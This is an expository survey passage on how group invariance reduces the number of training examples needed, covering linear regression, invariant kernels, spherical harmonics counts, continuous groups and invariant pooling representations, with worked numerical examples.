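An equivariant target can have an output with several entries. If it has k entries, there are dk weights, and the gain with many examples is σ²/(n − d − 1) times the number of dimensions that averaging removes from the space of weight matrices. The number of equivariant dimensions that remain is the product of each transformation's trace on the inputs and its trace on the outputs, averaged over the group. A transformation's trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix.

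For example, let the input and output both be lists of 30 numbers that shift together. The trace of a shift is the number of entries it leaves in place, which is 30 for the shift by zero and 0 for the others. The product of the input and output traces, averaged over the 30 shifts, is 30 × 30/30 = 30, so 30 of the 900 dimensions are equivariant. With 100 examples, the excess error summed over all outputs falls from 900/69 to 30/69 times the noise variance in one output. The equivariant functions apply the same 30 weights at every position, so they can compute much more than an average.

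### Averaging afterwards or restricting from the start

The formula describes output averaging, in which the learner fits all d weights and then discards part of the result. A learner could instead search only among invariant functions. For n > d + 1, Lawrence and colleagues calculated an excess error of σ²d₀/(n − d − 1) for output averaging, if the inputs are invariant, and σ²d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) for the restricted search.

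The denominators matter little when examples are plentiful. For the cyclic shifts with n = 100, the error is 1/69 of the noise variance for output averaging and 1/98 for the restricted fit. With few examples the difference is large. To match the 30/69 that ordinary least squares reaches with 100 examples, output averaging needs 34 examples and the restricted fit needs only five. The restricted fit estimates one weight, while output averaging requires estimating 30 weights before averaging reduces them to one. So the gain Elesedy and Zaidi calculated is a lower bound on what invariance can save in this setting, and it is compatible with findings elsewhere that output averaging gains little.

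### What the theorem requires

The assumed symmetry has to be correct. Elesedy shows in the thesis that if the target is not invariant, every invariant predictor has an excess error at least as large as the mean square of the target's non-invariant part. More examples cannot reduce the error below this level.

The distribution of the inputs must be invariant too. The theorem's Gaussian assumption ensures this, and Elesedy and Zaidi note that other distributions would also work if they are the same in every direction, have a density and have finite variance, though r(n,d) would change. Correlated inputs can fail to be invariant. Suppose there are two features, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.99, and the group flips the sign of the second. The label is invariant because it depends only on the first feature, but the input distribution is not, because a flip changes the correlation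 to −0.99.

The formula of Lawrence and colleagues gives an excess error of 2σ²/(n − 3) for ordinary least squares here, and about 50σ²/(n − 3) after output averaging. The two features are nearly equal, so the data determine the sum of their weights well but each weight separately very badly. The errors in the two weights almost cancel in the prediction, but averaging removes one weight and leaves the other's error uncancelled. Fitting only the first feature from the start avoids this problem and gives an excess error of σ²/(n − 2). Lawrence and colleagues prove that this restriction always helps in unpenalised least squares with n > d + 1, whatever the correlations. The harm from built-in invariance described earlier arises when there are more features than examples.

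Only the formula requires linearity. For a neural network whose input distribution is invariant, the split still guarantees that averaging a non-invariant predictor lowers its expected squared error, but the reduction may be very small if training has already made f⊥ small. Elesedy and Zaidi's theorem rules this out only for linear least squares, where label noise keeps the fitted function from becoming invariant at any finite number of examples.

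### The extension to kernels

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (Elesedy, 2021) extends the argument to kernel ridge regression, which can fit non-linear functions. A kernel k(x,y) measures the similarity of two inputs, and each prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. The learner minimises the squared error on the examples plus a penalty of strength ρ on the size of the function.

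A function space of this kind can have infinitely many dimensions, so counting the deleted ones no longer works. Elesedy replaces the count with an effective dimension D. Average k(x,y) over all transformations of y and subtract the result from k(x,y). Then D is the mean square of this difference over two independent random inputs. If the inputs and the target are invariant, the expected gain from output averaging is at least

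σ²D / (√n·M + ρ/√n)²,

plus a noiseless term that is never negative, where M is the largest similarity of any input to itself. The bound is strictly positive if the labels are noisy and the space contains any function that is not invariant. For a fixed penalty it shrinks like 1/n, as the linear gain does.

The thesis acknowledges an error in the 2021 paper. It keeps the noise term and restates the noiseless term as the mean square of the non-invariant part of the function that the same method would fit to noiseless labels. Under mild conditions, this term tends to zero as n grows, provided that averaging the kernel over transformations of its first input gives the same result as averaging over transformations of its second. Kernels that depend only on the distance between their two inputs meet this requirement if the group preserves distances.

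The linear theorem is not a special case of this bound, because the bound requires M to be finite and the similarity x·x has no upper limit for Gaussian inputs. The bound does apply to the linear kernel on a sphere whose coordinates each have variance 1, and Elesedy shows that D is then exactly d − d₀. For the 30 cyclic shifts, D is 29, the same count as before. But M is 30, so with 100 examples and a vanishing penalty the guaranteed gain is only 29/90,000 of the noise variance, or about 0.0003. The exact gain in the nearly identical Gaussian problem is 29/69, more than a thousand times as large. In the 2021 paper, Elesedy says the constant M is probably not optimal but expects the 1/n rate to be tight.

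## How large the saving is for smooth functions

In linear regression, restricting the search to invariant functions saved more examples than averaging outputs did. Researchers who assume only that the target function is smooth have found that invariance reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of |G|, by a power of the input dimension or, for continuous groups, by a factor that keeps growing as the required error shrinks. These results are compatible because they describe what happens as different quantities grow, and all are derived by counting the coefficients a learner has to estimate.

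### Kernels that ignore the nuisance

Kernel ridge regression gives its n training inputs the weights (K + nρI)⁻¹y, where K is the n × n table of kernel similarities among those inputs, y the list of labels, ρ the strength of the penalty and I the identity matrix. Changing the kernel is enough to build in an invariance.

The usual change is group averaging:

k_G(x,y) = (1/|G|) · Σ k(gx,y), with the sum over all g in G.

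One kernel for four-entry lists defines the similarity of two lists as the square of their dot product x·y. It gives (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) a similarity of 0, although they lie in the same orbit under cyclic shifts. The dot products of (0,0,1,1) with the four shifts of (1,1,0,0) are 0, 1, 2 and 1, so the similarity averaged over shifts is (0 + 1 + 4 + 1)/4 = 1.5. The averaged similarity of (1,1,0,0) to itself is also 1.5, but its averaged similarity to (1,0,1,0), which is in another orbit, is 1. Averaging the dot product without squaring it gives 1 in all three cases, so linear invariant learners cannot separate these orbits.

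A learner with the averaged kernel can only produce invariant functions, because any weighted sum of invariant similarities is invariant. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, proved that this restriction does not change how well the learner can approximate an invariant target. Their result covers kernels that depend only on x·y and groups that reorder the entries of a list. For any strength of penalty, the ordinary and averaged kernels give the same best compromise between a function's distance from the target and its size, because averaging a function over the group never moves it further from an invariant target and never increases its size. The ordinary kernel's best compromise is therefore already invariant.

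This makes the comparison fair in a way that the one in the centring argument was not. The two learners would do equally well with unlimited data, so any saving must come from the part of the error that depends on the sample.

### Fixed dimension, growing sample

Bietti and colleagues draw inputs uniformly from a sphere, so each input is a list of d numbers whose squares sum to 1. Any reasonable function on a sphere is a sum of spherical harmonics, which are the counterparts of sines and cosines on a circle. The degree k of a harmonic measures how fast it oscillates. Constants have degree 0 and linear functions degree 1.

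A rough calculation shows why the number of harmonics matters. Label noise of variance σ² makes every estimated coefficient uncertain and adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error, much as each dimension did in linear regression. Estimating q coefficients therefore adds about σ²q/n. Leaving out all harmonics above degree k adds about k^(−2s) if the target has s derivatives. On a sphere of m dimensions q grows like k^m, and the value of k that balances the two errors gives a total of order

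n^(−2s/(2s+m)).

If invariance divides q by a constant c, the noise term becomes σ²q/(cn), and the learner performs as if it had c times as many examples. (Kernel ridge regression has no sharp cut-off at degree k. Its penalty shrinks the high degrees more than the low ones, with much the same effect.)

We still need to find c. For lists of three numbers, we can count the harmonics exactly. A cyclic shift of the three coordinates rotates space by 120 degrees about the line where all three are equal, and swapping two coordinates reflects space in a plane through that line.

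| Highest degree | All harmonics | Invariant under the 3 cyclic shifts | Invariant under all 6 reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 49 | 17 | 12 |
| 30 | 961 | 321 | 176 |
| 100 | 10,201 | 3,401 | 1,751 |

The shifts divide the count by about 3 from the lowest degrees onward. The six reorderings also divide it by only 3 up to degree 2, after which the factor rises to 4.1, 5.5 and 5.8, slowly approaching 6. A learner that can estimate only the lowest degrees therefore gains nothing from knowing about the swaps as well as the shifts.

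Bietti and colleagues explain both the limit and the delay with a formula for the fraction of degree-k harmonics that are invariant. This fraction equals the correlation between the values of a random combination of degree-k harmonics at x and at gx, averaged over all inputs x and all g in the group. The correlation depends only on k and the angle between x and gx, and it is 1 when g is the identity. Any other g moves most inputs some distance, and at high degrees the harmonics oscillate so fast over that distance that the correlations cancel, leaving only the identity's share of the average, 1/|G|.

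The contributions of the other reorderings cancel faster when they move more of the input. A reordering splits the positions into cycles, and an entry that stays in place is a cycle by itself. A swap of two entries has d − 1 cycles, and its contribution falls only like 1/k, because the swap barely changes inputs in which those two entries are nearly equal. A cyclic shift other than the identity has at most d/2 cycles, and Bietti and colleagues prove that its contribution falls at least as fast as k^(6−d/2), which is very fast when d is large. The full factor of d for cyclic shifts therefore appears earlier than the full factor of d! for all reorderings. A smaller but still enormous part of the d! factor, of order (d/2 + 1)!/2, appears much sooner than the whole.

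Their main theorem uses these fractions to bound the error. Let ν be the largest invariant fraction at any degree above a cut-off that rises with the sample size. With n examples, the invariant kernel has the same error bound, including the constants, as the ordinary kernel with n/ν examples. As n grows, ν tends to 1/|G|.

That growth can be extremely slow. Suppose d = 20, the group contains all reorderings, and the target is only Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded. According to their estimate, the excess of ν over 1/|G| shrinks like n^(−1/21) at best, so halving it takes about two million times as much data.

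The group also does not change the exponent of the error. A Lipschitz target on this sphere has an error of order n^(−2/21) with either kernel, so halving the error takes about 1,400 times as many examples. Using the cyclic shifts is equivalent to multiplying the sample by 20, which lowers the error by only a quarter. A finite group therefore does not remove the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth of the required sample with the number of dimensions. Bietti and colleagues show that in the limit no other method can beat the |G|-fold improvement under the same assumptions. They give only an upper bound on the ordinary kernel's error, so this theorem by itself does not establish whether the error on invariant targets is as large as the bound allows.

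They illustrated the pattern with up to 5,000 training examples and a discontinuous target, made by averaging over the group a function that is 1 on a cap of the sphere and 0 elsewhere. With d = 6 and a target invariant under all reorderings, the kernel averaged over all 720 of them saved more examples than kernels averaged over smaller groups. With d = 12 they divided the list into blocks and shifted each block separately. Six blocks of two give a group of 64 elements, and two blocks of six give a group of 36. The larger group's advantage appeared later, as the count of cycles predicts, because it contains single swaps. (The same paper extends the theory to small deformations, which do not form a group.)

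### Growing dimension

A photograph has thousands of pixels, and no dataset is large enough to learn high-degree polynomials in that many dimensions. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, therefore let the dimension d grow with the sample size n, keeping n proportional to some power of d. Their inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere or from the vectors whose d entries are each +1 or −1.

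The degree-ℓ part of a target has about d^ℓ coefficients, up to a constant that depends on ℓ, so an ordinary kernel needs more than about d^ℓ examples to learn it. Mei and colleagues say that a group has degeneracy α if, at each fixed degree of at least α, invariance divides the number of coefficients by a factor of order d^α. This leaves about d^(ℓ−α) coefficients to estimate and reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of d^α.

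A list of 30 signs has 30 single entries, 435 products of two different entries and 4,060 products of three. Cyclic shifts, which form a group of degeneracy 1, leave 1, 15 and 136 invariant combinations, so the counts fall by factors of 30, 29 and just under 30.

The theorem of Mei and colleagues covers groups with α of at most 1. If the number of examples n lies well between d^(ℓ−α) and d^(ℓ+1−α), the invariant kernel learns the part of the target up to degree ℓ almost perfectly and almost nothing of the rest. Its error is therefore the mean square of the target's higher-degree part, up to a term that vanishes as d grows. An earlier theorem gives the same result for ordinary kernels, with thresholds at d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1). Both theorems give the actual error for each particular target, whereas most earlier theory compared upper bounds or worst cases. In this setting, then, an ordinary kernel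 needs about d^α times as many examples as an invariant one, so it does not find the symmetry unaided. Averaging its outputs over the transformations barely improves it here, but training it on every transformed copy of the examples gives exactly the invariant kernel's predictor.

Making the hidden units of a random-features model invariant also reduces the number of units needed by the same factor, d^α. A random-features model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at random values.

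A shift group can be infinite and still have degeneracy 1. Mei and colleagues consider signals on a circle made of only d sine, cosine and constant components. The shift can be any real distance, so the group and most of its orbits are infinite. Shifting by a distance u multiplies the complex Fourier coefficient at frequency p by a phase whose angle is proportional to p·u. A product of two coefficients is therefore invariant only if their frequencies sum to zero. Of the d(d+1)/2 possible products, (d+1)/2 meet this condition, which is one in d. The saving is thus a factor of d, the same as for a list of d entries under its d shifts. Intuitively, a signal without fine detail hardly changes under a tiny shift, so the extra copies add almost no information.

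Shifting a square image of d pixels only horizontally gives α = ½, so the saving is √d, the number of columns. The theorem does not cover reordering all the entries. For lists of 30 signs, reordering leaves one invariant combination of polynomials at each degree, so it divides the number of polynomials of degree 3 by 4,060, far less than the group's 2.7 × 10³² elements. The reduction at a given degree cannot exceed the number of polynomials of that degree, however large the group is.

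Mei and colleagues tested the staircase with d = 30 and noiseless labels. Their linear, quadratic and cubic targets were the sum of the entries, the sum of products of neighbouring entries, and the sum of products of three consecutive entries. They compared an ordinary kernel, which describes training in an extremely wide five-layer network, with the average of that kernel over cyclic shifts. The ordinary kernel's error dropped at sample sizes of order d, d² and d³ for the three targets, and the averaged kernel's error dropped at order 1, d and d². Ignoring constants, the averaged kernel needs about a thousand examples for the cubic target, while the ordinary kernel needs tens of thousands.

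They then turned to MNIST, shifting each 28 × 28 digit image horizontally and vertically by random amounts, with wrap-around. This makes the labels and the input distribution invariant under a group of 784 shifts. But the images are far from uniform on a sphere, since slow changes in brightness across an image account for much more of the variation than fine detail does. Theory for such data replaces d with an effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the images vary substantially.

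To vary the effective dimension, the researchers kept only the T strongest Fourier components of the images, with T between 20 and 784. For each T, they fitted parallel curves to the two kernels' classification errors and measured the saving from the horizontal distance between the curves. The invariant kernel needed far fewer examples at every T. The saving grew in proportion to T at first and then levelled off, although the group had 784 elements in every run. This is good evidence that the saving depends on the effective dimension rather than the size of the group. However, the researchers defined their estimate of the effective dimension as the saving itself and checked only how it varied with T.

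### Continuous groups

Bietti and colleagues treat finite groups acting on spheres. Behrooz Tahmasebi and Stefanie Jegelka, in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, allow any compact group that acts smoothly on a compact manifold, which is a curved space, such as a sphere or a torus, that looks flat at small scales. They assume that the target has s derivatives, in the sense that these have a finite mean square. The excess error of kernel ridge regression with an invariant kernel is then at most a constant times

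(σ² · vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s+m/2)),

where M is the manifold, vol(M/G) is the volume of the quotient space and m its dimension, with s > m/2. They also prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error for all such targets, except for the constant.

For a finite group, the quotient space has the same dimension as M and 1/|G| of its volume, provided that only the identity leaves every point in place. The formula then gives the |G|-fold saving again. A continuous group can also lower the dimension m, which appears in the formula's exponent.

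The dimension m equals the dimension of M, minus the dimension of the group, plus the smallest dimension, over all points, of the set of transformations that hold a point fixed. For example, M could be the surface of a globe, with labels that stay the same under rotation about its axis. The surface has two dimensions and the group of rotations has one. Away from the poles, only the trivial rotation holds a point fixed, so m = 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. An invariant function depends only on latitude, and the quotient space is a line from pole to pole.

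With s = 2, the exponent is 2/(2+1) = 2/3 without invariance and 2/(2+½) = 4/5 with it. Cutting the error tenfold takes 10^(3/2) ≈ 32 times as much data for the ordinary method and 10^(5/4) ≈ 18 times as much for the invariant one. Cutting it a thousandfold takes about 32,000 times as much data for the ordinary method and about 5,600 times as much for the invariant one. The saving grows with the accuracy required, so it can't be given as a single factor.

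The saving comes from having fewer harmonics to estimate. The globe has (k+1)² harmonics up to degree k, of which k + 1 depend only on latitude. Invariance to rotation about the polar axis leaves only those k + 1, which divides the count by 11 at degree 10 and by 101 at degree 100. An infinite group therefore gives a finite saving at any given sample size, and the saving grows as more data let the learner fit higher degrees.

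Tahmasebi and Jegelka's proof relies on a general version of this count. They replace degree with the eigenvalue of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, another measure of how fast a function oscillates, and count all invariant functions up to a given eigenvalue. Bietti and colleagues compare the counts separately at each degree, a method that can fail on other manifolds. On a torus, let the group consist of the identity and a half-turn in one direction. Functions with an even number of oscillations in that direction are invariant, and the rest average to zero over the group. The invariant fraction of all functions up to a given eigenvalue approaches ½ as the eigenvalue grows, but the fraction at each single eigenvalue does not, because at some eigenvalues every function is invariant and at others none is.

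The formula gives a saving of a factor of m! for a task on sets of m elements, m² for images of m × m pixels, and 2^m for m eigenvectors with arbitrary signs. For point clouds in three dimensions, invariance to the order of the points gives a factor of m!, and invariance to shifts and rotations lowers the dimension from 3m to 3m − 6. With ten points and s = 16, the lower dimension means that a tenfold cut in error takes 56 times the data instead of 87. But the theorem requires s to exceed half the dimension, which means more than 15 derivatives for ten points without invariance and more than 392 for a 28 × 28 image. Such a strong assumption hides the curse of dimensionality. The factors are also limits that hold only for very large samples.

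Invariance also reduces dimension when the data have no labels. *Group Invariant Spectral Embedding* (2026) studies methods that assign coordinates to data points based on how similar the points are to each other. It finds that invariant kernels lower the dimension governing the required sample size by the dimension of the group.

### Large groups and unknown groups

Computing the invariant kernel by averaging over all reorderings of 30 entries requires summing 2.7 × 10³² terms for every pair of inputs, so a theorem about the kernel's sample complexity might apply to a predictor that nobody can compute.

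*Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (2025) removed this obstacle for finite groups. Its method estimates the target's coefficients from the data and then projects them onto the invariant functions. The projection needs only a set of transformations that generate the whole group by composition. Every finite group has such a set with at most log₂|G| members, or 107 for the reorderings of 30 entries. The resulting predictor is exactly invariant, and its error is guaranteed to fall at the same rate as that of ordinary kernel ridge regression, but the guarantee does not include a |G|-fold gain.

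An infinite group may have no finite generating set. In *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026) instead draw a small number of group elements at random and prove that, with high probability, these suffice for an accurate projection. The running time depends on the number of examples and the dimension but not on the size of the group, provided one can sample uniformly from it.

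They also drop the assumption that the learner knows the symmetry. Suppose that the target is invariant under an unknown subgroup of a known finite group, and that the subgroup contains at least a fraction κ of the group's elements. Their algorithm finds the subgroup from the data in time polynomial in 1/κ. For function spaces of finite dimension, it needs at most a constant factor more labelled examples than the best method that knows the subgroup in advance. This result depends on the known group containing the true subgroup, and on the subgroup not being too small a part of it.

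### Training at one size and predicting at another

All these rates assume inputs of one fixed size, but sets and graphs vary in size, and a user may want to train on small ones and predict on large ones. In *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) calculated how many examples this takes. Their learner trains on n examples with d elements each and must then predict accurately on inputs of every size from d upwards.

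The task is impossible without some link between sizes, so they assume that one rule holds at every size. One can think of the rule as a weighted sum of patterns, such as the average of the elements or the average product of two of them, with weights that do not depend on the size. The learner estimates the weights at size d and reuses them at other sizes.

The difficulty is the number of invariant polynomials. For a set of d numbers, the number of linearly independent invariant polynomials of degree k equals the number of ways to write k as a sum of at most d positive whole numbers. With three elements, this count grows polynomially, from 14 at degree 10 to 884 at degree 100. Without a limit on the number of elements, it grows from 42 to more than 190 million over the same range.

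Suppose the part of the target above degree k has a mean square of order k^(−τ). At a fixed size d, the error for sets of numbers then falls like n^(−τ/(τ+d)). Invariance to reordering changes the constant but not this exponent, in line with the theorem of Bietti and colleagues. If the predictor has to work at all larger sizes, the error falls only like (log n)^(−2τ), and even more slowly for graphs. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that no method can do better in the worst case. The error falls like a power of n again if the high-degree part of the target shrinks exponentially. For sets of numbers, a mean square of order exp(−a·k^ν) with ν greater than ½ brings the error close to 1/n. For graphs, ν has to exceed 1.

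They describe this as an exponential separation between the two tasks, which is correct as n grows with d fixed. At realistic sample sizes, however, the logarithmic rate can be the smaller one. With τ = 2 and ten elements, the rates are n^(−1/6) and (log n)^(−4), and ignoring constants, the first falls below the second only beyond about 10⁴⁹ examples. The logarithmic guarantee also covers the training size, so it may well be the more useful of the two even there.

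*Invariant Kernels* (2025) also uses the idea that the number of invariant polynomials at a fixed degree stops growing once the inputs are large enough, applying it to kernels of finite rank. Both works assume that a single rule governs inputs of all sizes. If the rule changes slightly with size, some error remains however many small examples the learner has.

### When one example counts as |G| examples

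Practitioners often reason that an example with |G| transformed copies is worth |G| examples. *The Three Stages of Learning Dynamics in High-dimensional Kernel Methods* (Ghosh, Mei and Yu, 2021) showed that this is true in one setting, where the transformations are cyclic shifts of d entries. As d grows, training an ordinary kernel on n examples and all their shifts is equivalent to training it on nd independent examples.

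They simulated this with d = 400, n = 8,000 and a target with linear, quadratic and cubic parts of equal variance. Since 8,000 is d^1.5, the theory predicts that the ordinary kernel learns only the linear part and leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained, while the invariant kernel also learns the quadratic part and leaves one third. The simulated steps were less sharp than predicted, but the invariant kernel did generalise better. It also took longer to fit its training data, so faster training does not imply better generalisation.

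The reasoning holds when a predictor's errors at x and at its transformed copies are uncorrelated. Averaging |G| values whose errors have equal variance and an average pairwise correlation c multiplies the variance by

(1 + (|G| − 1)·c) / |G|.

This is 1/|G| if c is zero. The formula explains the earlier results in linear regression with 30 weights. The errors at two different cyclic shifts of an input are uncorrelated on average, so averaging over the 30 shifts gives the full factor of 30. Flipping one sign hardly changes the prediction, so c is 28/30 and averaging achieves little. Flipping 29 signs together makes c equal to −28/30, which is why a group of two elements can match the 30 shifts. *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (Nembé, 2026) derives a similar identity for covariance estimates and also concludes that the group's size does not determine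 the gain.

For smooth targets, the errors at x and gx become uncorrelated once the learner's resolution is fine enough to tell the two points apart. A modest sample is enough for this when the group is small and moves every input a long way, as the cyclic shifts do. The reorderings of a long list may require more examples than any dataset could contain, because most inputs have some reordering that barely moves them, as with the ten points in the unit square. A continuous group always includes transformations too small for the learner to detect, so its number of elements doesn't indicate how large the saving is.

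The rule also does not carry over automatically from kernels to neural networks. *Statistical Learning Guarantees for Group-Invariant Barron Functions* (2025) covers functions that networks with one hidden layer approximate efficiently. Its bound on how well this class can fit coin-flip labels is the same with or without invariance. The bound may be loose, so invariance could still help, but a reduction that depends on |G| would require further assumptions about the input distribution.

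## Representations that are invariant but still tell objects apart

Every reduction in labelled examples so far came from treating each orbit as a single point. A constant function does this too, but it is useless because it sends all orbits to the same point.

A representation is a function that turns an input into a list of numbers, which the learner uses instead of the input. It is selective if it gives different outputs to inputs from different orbits. Anselmi and colleagues require both invariance and selectivity, so two images have the same representation exactly when one is a transformed copy of the other.

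The sum of the entries is an invariant representation of the sixteen lists of zeros and ones, but it isn't selective. It takes only five values on the six orbits, because (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0) both sum to 2. A learner that sees only the sum can choose among 2⁵ = 32 yes-or-no rules instead of the 64 that are invariant under cyclic shifts, so it needs fewer examples to find the best one. But if the label is "yes" when two ones are neighbours, and all sixteen lists are equally likely, the best of the 32 rules is wrong on (1,0,1,0) and (0,1,0,1), which is one list in eight, however many examples the learner gets. An invariant representation reduces the number of rules the learner can choose among, and if it is also selective, the remaining rules still include the target.

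The centring oracle has both properties because it undoes the shift and keeps every pixel of the object. Anselmi and colleagues aimed to build a representation with the same properties without using an oracle.

### An orbit as a probability distribution

Applying a transformation g, chosen uniformly at random from a compact group, to an image I produces a random image with distribution P_I. For (1,1,0,0) under cyclic shifts, P_I gives probability ¼ to each of four lists, and for (1,0,1,0) it gives ½ to each of two.

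Two images share an orbit exactly when they have the same distribution. If I′ = hI, then applying a random g to I′ is the same as applying gh to I, and gh is also uniformly random. Conversely, P_I puts all its probability on the orbit of I, and different orbits have no member in common, so images from different orbits have different distributions. The map from I to P_I is therefore invariant and selective. (The 2015 paper also assumes that the order of two transformations never matters, but the argument works without this.)

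A distribution over images of 10,000 pixels is far too large to estimate, so the next step replaces it with distributions of single numbers. Each number is the inner product of the randomly transformed image with a fixed image t, called a template. The inner product multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. It is random because the transformation is random, and a histogram can describe its distribution. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that two distributions in any number of dimensions are equal if they give the same distribution of inner products with every template of length 1. The histograms for all templates together therefore identify the orbit.

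There are infinitely many templates, so nobody can use them all. In one sense a single template is enough, because a randomly chosen one separates any two given orbits with probability 1. But an unlucky choice can fail. For example, the template (1,0,0,0) picks out one entry at a time, so it gives two 1s and two 0s for both (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0). Even a template that separates two orbits may do so by a difference too small to measure.

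Anselmi and colleagues therefore define a distance between orbits. For each template, they take the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the cumulative distribution at s is the fraction of inner products that are at most s), and they average this gap over all templates. With K random templates, the average over those K estimates the distance. For n images, the estimate is within ε of the true distance for every pair, with probability at least 1 − δ², if

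K ≥ (2/(cε²)) · log(n/δ),

where c is a constant. The proof adds up the chance of a large error over all pairs of images, as the covering-number bound did over all balls, and takes the chance for a single pair from Hoeffding's inequality. With the usual constant in that inequality, c is 2, so a thousand images need 921 templates for ε = δ = 0.1, and a million images need only 1,612.

The formula does not contain the number of pixels, but it guarantees separation only for orbits more than ε apart, and the distance between orbits can depend on the number of pixels. Under cyclic shifts, an image of pure noise with d pixels has d inner products with a template, and the cumulative distributions for two such images differ by an amount of order 1/√d. For 10,000 pixels this difference is about 0.01, so ε must be about that small, and the formula then requires tens of thousands of templates.

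### Recognising an object from one view

Computing these histograms directly would require seeing each new object in every position. Anselmi and colleagues avoid this with an identity. If the transformations preserve inner products, as wrap-around shifts and rotations do, then

⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product of a and b. Shifting the image to the right has the same effect on the inner product as shifting the template to the left. As g runs through the group, so does g⁻¹, so one image compared with all the transformed templates gives the same set of numbers as all the transformed images compared with one template.

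A system can therefore store each template with its transformed copies, like the frames of a movie, and compare a new image with every frame. The resulting histograms, which Anselmi and colleagues call the image's signature, are invariant even though the system has seen the object only once. The stored frames need no labels and may show objects unrelated to those the system will later recognise. The system also needs no formula for the transformation, since the frames contain it implicitly.

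For the template (1,1,0,0) under cyclic shifts, the four frames are (1,1,0,0), (0,1,1,0), (0,0,1,1) and (1,0,0,1).

| Input | Responses to the four frames | Mean | Mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (0,1,1,0) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (1,0,1,0) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shifting the first input only reorders its responses. The third input, from another orbit, has different responses but the same mean.

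### What each kind of pooling keeps

Any rule that combines the responses without regard to their order gives an invariant number. The choice of rule affects only how much information the number retains about the distribution of responses.

Average pooling keeps the mean response, which is an invariant linear function of the input. Under cyclic shifts, this mean therefore depends only on the sum of the input's entries, however many templates there are. Average pooling is useful only if a non-linear function acts on each response before averaging.

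One such function is a threshold, whose average output is the fraction of responses above it. Several thresholds together give the whole cumulative distribution. In the example, a quarter of the responses to (1,1,0,0) exceed 1.5, and none of the responses to (1,0,1,0) do.

Powers are another choice. Squaring the responses before averaging is called energy pooling, and it separates the two orbits in the table. Higher powers give more weight to the largest responses. The p-th root of the mean p-th power for (1,1,0,0) is 1.22 for p = 2 and 1.74 for p = 10, and it approaches the maximum, 2, as p grows. Average, energy and maximum pooling thus belong to one family, and Anselmi and colleagues prove that all the powers together identify the distribution. (The 2015 paper takes absolute values before raising to a power, which cannot distinguish an image from its negative. Ordinary powers avoid this.)

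Energy pooling alone cannot tell some objects apart, however many templates it uses. Under cyclic shifts, the mean square of the responses depends on the input only through its power spectrum, which contains the strength of each frequency but not its phase. The lists (0,1,2,3) and (3,2,1,0) are mirror images with the same power spectrum, and no shift turns one into the other. With the template (1,2,0,0), the first list gives the responses 2, 5, 8 and 3, and the second gives 7, 4, 1 and 6. Both sets of responses have a mean of 4.5 and squares that add up to 102. Their cubes add up to 672 and 624, so pooling the cubes distinguishes the two lists.

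For signals defined on the group itself, such as a list under its cyclic shifts, averaging cubes over all possible templates gives the same information as the triple correlation, which is the sum of f(g)·f(gg₁)·f(gg₂) over all g, for every pair of shifts g₁ and g₂. Sanborn and Miolane (2023), in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks*, use it as a pooling layer because it is the lowest-degree polynomial invariant that separates all orbits, provided that none of the signal's Fourier coefficients is zero (or, for groups in which order matters, that the matrices replacing those coefficients are invertible). Noise makes an exact zero very unlikely in a photograph, but the simple list (1,1,0,0) has one.

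Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues (2026), in *bispectrum*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because of the information missing from the power spectrum. They projected handwritten digits onto a sphere, trained classifiers on unrotated digits and tested them on rotated ones. One classifier used the power spectrum, and another used a reduced form of the bispectrum, which is the Fourier version of the triple correlation. Both representations are invariant to rotation, but accuracy was 77.7% with the power spectrum and 95.8% with the bispectrum. Making the power-spectrum network 48 times larger raised its accuracy only to 80.1%, so the main limit was the missing information rather than classifier size. The bispectrum also did better at every size of training set. The reduced form is conjectured, but not yet proven, to separate almost all orbits on the sphere. The conjecture is supported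 by the reconstruction of all 32 test signals up to rotation.

### How many templates maximum pooling needs

With enough templates, maximum pooling can distinguish any two objects that are not transformed versions of each other. Cahill, Iverson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Group-invariant max filtering* that, for a finite group of length-preserving transformations of lists of d numbers, 2d templates in general position separate all orbits. Sanborn and Miolane call maximum pooling "excessively" invariant because many unrelated sets of responses have the same maximum, which is true when there is only one template.

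The proof counts dimensions. A template fails on two inputs x and y from different orbits if it gives them the same maximum. It must then be perpendicular to the difference between some member of x's orbit and some member of y's. There are finitely many such differences, so the template must lie in one of finitely many subspaces, each with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Each failure therefore imposes one condition. A pair of inputs has 2d coordinates, but rescaling both inputs together doesn't change which templates fail, which leaves 2d − 1 degrees of freedom. For 2d templates to fail on the same pair, the pair would have to satisfy 2d conditions, one more than its degrees of freedom, so 2d templates in general position never all fail together. *Injectivity, stability, and positive definiteness of max filtering* (2022) extends the result to infinite groups whose orbits are closed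 sets, such as rotations.

For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, this means 20,000 templates. That is more than the 921 templates needed for a thousand images, but it covers every possible image and keeps only one number per template instead of a histogram.

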